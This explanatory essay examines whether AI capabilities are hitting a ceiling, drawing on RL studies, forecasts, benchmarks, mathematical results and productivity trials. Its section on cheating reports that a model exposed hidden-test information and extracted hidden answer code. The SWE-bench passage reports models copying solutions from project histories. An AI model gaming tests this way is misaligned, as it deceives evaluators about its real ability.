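| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
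| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants an answer now, but it has lost problem B altogether.

This is roughly what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

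A model that makes hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems that the base model solved, at least one of its correct answers came from valid reasoning. Guessing is an even less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote, which suggests that it could already produce them without the extra training.

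The pattern still appears in *What Broke & Why* (2026), which reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems Qwen3-14B solved on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that training lets the model solve essentially no problems that it couldn't solve before.

### Losses can hide gains

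Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check.) In a common set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can't raise that score. But the extra training can make the model's attempts more alike, so that it solves fewer of the other problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, one model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

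Chen and colleagues then tracked individual problems. Early in training, some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model outperformed the base model on difficult benchmarks when each model had 256 attempts per problem. So the fall in the total doesn't prove that training adds nothing. It may result largely from a wasteful training method, which developers can change.

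Researchers at NVIDIA had already made a related objection in 2025. In their ProRL paper, they trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of problems. They reported that it could solve some problems that its base model failed to solve, no matter how many attempts the base model was given.

However, no finite number of failed attempts can prove that a problem was out of a model's reach. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one therefore depends partly on how many attempts researchers count, much as the earlier dispute was partly about how to score arithmetic answers.

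Compounding makes the distinction even less clear. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. Training has only improved steps the model could already do, but users can now get a solution they would almost never have got before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that training on solvable parts lets a model construct complex lines of reasoning that the base model lacked.

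Several experiments support it, within limits. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on the game carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to unfamiliar arrangements of the operations, though some arrangements stayed difficult. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies, so the test material could not have appeared in the pre-training text. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt, but only if it had already mastered each skill separately. A model that had learned the combined task from worked examples got 90% right when the facts and lines of reasoning were familiar, and 18% when they were new.

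### Agents that search

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked the same question about models that use tools. Finding the nationality of a film's director can take two searches, and the model can't write the second until it has read the result of the first. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions that required searches, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question.

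On 100 questions of this two-step kind, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81, gaining five and losing one. On 100 mathematics problems, where it had no tools and no training, it gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning really does extend what agents can do. The numbers are too small for that much confidence. Only six of the two-step results changed, and six tosses of a fair coin split five to one or more unevenly over a fifth of the time. Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model that learned from expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that this copy couldn't and missed one that the copy solved.

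*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, calls the debate unresolved but describes a consensus that the answer depends on the base model. Reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce new abilities on problems near the limit of its competence. On problems far beyond that limit there is little to reward, so some researchers propose starting with easier ones, as in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

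If Yue and colleagues are right, sceptics have a serious argument. Reinforcement learning would eventually stop producing gains once it had drawn out the base model's existing abilities, and further progress would depend on better pre-training, which is expensive and limited by data shortages. Yue and colleagues did find that a small model can exceed its base by learning from a stronger model's solutions, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. They limit their conclusion to current training methods and suggest longer training and interaction with an environment as ways forward.

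Even then, the ceiling would be well above the level their models reached. Across six training methods, the trained model's success rate on the first attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts. Some users, such as hackers, can already reach that higher level without training the model further, because they can check the results and keep trying.

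Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the most capable commercial models because the companies generally don't release the base versions.

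## How have predictions of a ceiling fared?

People have predicted a ceiling on neural networks for years. Some of their predictions, and some of the optimists' promises, were specific enough to check.

### Two predictions from 2022

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) He argued that scaling laws are observed patterns that may stop holding, and that the field might already be close to diminishing returns. He also argued that a lower loss isn't the same as comprehension. He proposed combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

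The title of Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" failed as a forecast of AI capabilities within about a year, when OpenAI released GPT-4. His complaint about reliability, that language models make things up, still holds. But he set no date or score that would have proved him wrong, so readers can reasonably disagree about how well the essay has aged.

Yann LeCun made a more specific prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He said a model trained on text would therefore never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could say what happens to the object.

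By then the podcast was on the web, so that one answer proves little. But LeCun had probably underestimated text. It includes many descriptions of spilled drinks and jolted carts, and a model can learn the rule from them even if nobody states it. His broader view, that language models have a weak grasp of the physical world, has more support. For example, even the best model made mistakes on BrainBench's questions about unstated physical facts. LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

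### Five measurements

Later predictions are easier to judge, because several organisations now give successive models the same tests.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model that can run code and use other tools. It fits a curve of this form to the results:

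$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is one hour and *β* is 1, the model completes half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth since GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes almost all of them, METR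 can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to one half.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. It has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The scale has no natural unit, so a steady rise doesn't mean that users would notice the same improvement every year.

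The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people and, it hopes, impossible to solve by memorising. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the model has to discover the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems.

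| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026, OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3, same harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
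| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The scores in the last row aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in many FrontierMath problems and corrected the set in June 2026, leaving 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The correction can't account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

None of these series had levelled off below the top of its scale. Some of the tests are now nearly useless for tracking progress, because a score of 97% leaves little room for improvement. A sceptic can still object that companies work hard to do well on famous tests, and the scores may not carry over to ordinary work. But anyone who said in 2025 that current systems were stuck at a few per cent on these puzzles was proved wrong within about a year.

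### GPT-5 and the "age of scaling"

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many people found it disappointing. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* The criticism had some basis, because GPT-5 was a smaller step from its immediate predecessors than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3, and OpenAI had encouraged people to expect much more.

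But models did get much better. METR's estimate of the longest time horizon more than tripled in the six months after GPT-5, and Epoch's index rose by 17 points in thirteen months, which is at least as fast as before. The critics had judged the whole method by one product, although OpenAI had very likely used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

Ilya Sutskever made a more careful argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He expected current approaches to go some distance and then "peter out", mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He said a hundred times more computation would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

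It is too early to say whether he was right, because nobody has yet trained a model with a hundred times the computation of late 2025. Current approaches have improved considerably since then without obviously levelling off. Sceptics who quote Sutskever should also mention that he thought a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was perhaps five to twenty years away. He also runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is relying on new research to compete with rivals that have more computers.

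### Promises that came too early

The optimists' record is also poor. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. Part of his mistake was treating that task as the whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, so a hospital can't replace them with a program that only reads images.

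Company heads have missed their own dates too. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Musk also said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and few people would claim that it was. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei's prediction. He was too early even about his own company, though not by much, and most other companies were presumably further behind.

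In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, thought at the time that AI would help most with tedious work such as searching the literature.

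Both sides have made bad forecasts, but about different things. Several of the failed promises were about how soon AI would replace workers or drive cars on public roads, which depends on employers, regulators and liability as well as the technology. The failed predictions of a ceiling were mostly about what a model could do in a test. Someone who expected AI to improve quickly but change the economy slowly would have been more accurate than either side.

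### Mathematics in 2026

Two months after the retracted Erdős claim, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved a small open problem with a technique from a different area of algebraic geometry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Other mathematicians had not yet reviewed the result.

Larger results followed quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven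 Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI took up the problem after hearing rivals were close, reportedly spent millions of dollars on it and ran 10,000 agents. Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge were following. Some accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. If the accusation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do without help.

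On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 of them as significant results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians would have named as the most famous open problem in their subject. It concerns the zeta function,

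$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

The sum makes sense only when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to other values. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that the extended function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly one half. The position of these zeros controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, then for every *x* above 2,657

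$$\left|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)\right|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where *π*(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is a standard estimate of that number. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, well within the limit of about 550. Computers had confirmed many such cases, but no amount of checking could cover every *x*.

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

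Claude can produce convincing nonsense, so it matters how the checkers verified the proof. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Lean has had bugs, so the checkers also used kernels that other people had written in different programming languages, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the programs have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers worked on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

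International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which guards against a valid proof of the wrong statement. The checkers also found no unproven assumptions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks separately and found no errors. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Bloomberg he had verified the proof on his own computer.

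The theorem is almost certainly true, but people don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand all of it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, told reporters that nobody does. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. It hasn't decided how its rules apply to a proof that relied so heavily on AI.

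In a note quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. He says Claude then supplied many of the technical advances, including an unexpected choice at a central step, and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks and used an internal version of Claude. This is one Anthropic employee's account, but nobody has suggested that he could have written 17 million lines of correct Lean by himself in that time.

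The result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat their training text. Claude's proof takes a different approach from a rival draft that it might have seen. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote that draft, which is over 900 pages long, without AI, and it had been circulating among mathematicians for months. Masullo says it still has many problems.

### Who saw it coming?

Hardly anyone expected the result so soon. About five weeks before the announcement, Tao said that settling the hypothesis would need something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a date. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 a week before the announcement. Superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

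Even Anthropic was too cautious about the prospect of a proof. Howlett (2026), in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, reported in August that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. Anthropic said then that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. It may have been right about those methods, because Alpöge's timeline of the eventual proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

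A single surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster who said 10%, since one in ten such events should happen. These forecasts all erred in the same direction, though. People had also named the problem in advance, so an AI company couldn't have made its models look good by picking one that turned out to be easy. At least one person, Matt Schwartz, did expect a proof. In December 2024 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

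Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the week after the announcement, the odds on betting markets that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. thezvi, who is very worried about AI, called that an overreaction.

Mathematics may also be a special case, because a computer can check with certainty whether a model's argument works. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that the methods should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. He is probably right that some of that work is testable, such as making a training program run faster, but deciding which research direction is worth a year of computation is much harder to test.

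### The cryptography warning

An advance in mathematics can have practical consequences when security depends on a problem being hard. RSA encryption, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large primes whose product is a given number. Nobody has proved that this is hard, so a new discovery could make it easy.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. It called these discoveries, together with concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat". But in a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports both statements.

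The two statements are compatible. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until somebody can read them, and replacing encryption across a government takes years. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet is therefore still a reason to start. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies urged everyone to do the same.

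Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. The attack would need a quantum computer far better than any that exists, and Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security. The NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery but wouldn't name the companies that made it.

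The public therefore doesn't know what the AI systems found. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. Those two families of encryption protect much of the internet. The NSA's guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them, and the experts quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* said the announcements didn't mean current encryption was broken. Until somebody publishes the discovery, it is much weaker evidence against a ceiling than a proof anyone can download and check.

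### Do these systems still use "current methods"?

Some critics accept most of these results but deny that they refute the ceiling claim. In July 2025 Marcus published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He argued that recent models had improved because developers had connected them to symbolic tools, such as software that runs code, roughly as he had recommended. By this account, making neural networks bigger did reach a limit, and companies got past it by adding these tools.

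The Riemann proof partly supports him. Nobody would have had reason to trust Claude's argument without Lean's kernel, a traditional program that follows explicit rules and does not learn. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the surrounding software can matter. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

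However, the underlying techniques and tools aren't new. By March 2022, when Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 follow instructions and had trained a version that could search the web. Google researchers had described how a chain of thought improves answers, and Lean was almost a decade old. Developers have since made many improvements and used all of these on a far larger scale, but none of that required a discovery comparable to backpropagation.

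If "current methods" means pre-training alone, the claim that they have a ceiling is at least defensible, given the cost of each further gain. But it has little bearing on the danger, because no leading company relies on pre-training alone any more. If the term covers everything that companies now do, a ceiling would be reassuring, but the measurements since 2022 are strong evidence against one. It isn't fair for a sceptic to defend an old forecast with the narrow definition and then use the broad one to tell people they are safe.

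Marcus has made one bet that avoids the problem. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed on ten tasks. Marcus wins if AI systems of any kind can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. One task is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Another is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, with little or no human help.

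## Do test scores reflect ability in real work?

Most of the evidence that language models keep improving comes from tests. A sceptic can accept every score and still doubt that the models have become much more useful. Companies choose which tests to aim for, and most tests consist of tidy problems that a computer can mark, while few jobs do. If the scores reflected ability in real work, programmers who use AI should be far faster, and everyone should have noticed a flood of new software. But a careful trial in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. On this view, the ceiling is on useful work rather than on test scores. This is the sceptics' best empirical argument, and parts of it hold up.

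### Leaked answers and broken questions

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard test of whether a model can program. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. For each problem, the model gets a description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's repair.

OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. One reason was contamination, which means that a model has already seen the test material in training and so looks better than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, could recite details of the description and the official repair, including the line numbers. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled official repairs.

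The other reason was faulty tasks, which can make a model look worse than it is. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

If those 82 problems were nearly impossible to pass honestly, a flawless programmer would have scored about 84% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score's slow rise, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, then looks like a method approaching its limit in large part because the test itself had a ceiling.

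OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

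A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. Even by the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. Models have also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

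The lax tests were there from the start, so they alone can't explain a rise from 23% to 80%, though memorising and copying may explain some of it. The trend is still evidence of progress, but the exact figure is unreliable.

### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and attempts. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses.

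The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model playing in it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
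| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Neither score is wrong, but scores are comparable only when they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous improvement.

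A poor harness can also hide an ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. The low official scores reflected the harness as much as the model, which makes them weak evidence of a ceiling. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because people who want results will use the harness that gets them.

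However, ARC Prize itself points out that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### When a model cheats

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon varied greatly depending on how METR scored such attempts.

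| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, which is a reason for some caution, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

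The sceptic is right that a score inflated by cheating overstates how well a model does honest work. But that is a poor reason to feel safe, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software is a form of hacking, and here the model did it against the rules of its task.

### Half the time is not enough

Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on an older set of tasks, the model's time horizon was nearly five hours at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

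Some gap is inevitable, because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

of its 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half for Opus 4.5. The measured horizon is less than a third of that. The likeliest explanation is that difficulty depends on much more than length, so that the model fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones. The curve METR fits to its results, taken literally, would put the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That is surely too low, but someone who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 can learn very little from a headline of "five hours".

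Even the 50% figure is imprecise. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

Later models have much longer 50% horizons, so the gap isn't a fixed ceiling. But it explains how a model can do something astonishing in a demonstration and still need constant supervision. A model that succeeds half the time is very useful when its work is easy to check, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, but it may save no time if a person has to check every line.

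### Are programmers faster with AI?

The field study sceptics cite most is a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

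The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. But the trial is good evidence that people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable.

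An earlier trial found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task, and those with AI finished about 21% faster, again with a wide margin of error. The Google engineers did better despite using older AI, from summer 2024, probably because of the choice of task. Becker's developers were working on code they knew intimately, in projects with very high standards and more than a million lines on average, where an assistant is less useful if it lacks information about local conventions.

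In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the newcomers finished 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so the data don't establish that AI sped up either group.

METR (2026) calls these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because a coin toss decided whether AI was allowed. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150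 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

This explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' opinions of how much AI helps them, and the first trial showed how wrong such opinions can be. People may also prefer working with AI because it is less tiring. The 19% slowdown is fair evidence that the models of early 2025 did not make experts faster, but it is a mistake to quote it in late 2026 as a fact about AI in general.

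### More code, and more of it to read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the output of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually reviews before the change goes in. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

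AI didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues also compared developers who had taken up AI with others in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. They argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in code begun since 2022 and 12% in older code, though the smaller gain could be chance. This difference helps to reconcile the study with METR's first trial, whose developers worked on large, mature projects. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools, and the study couldn't measure what the extra code was worth.

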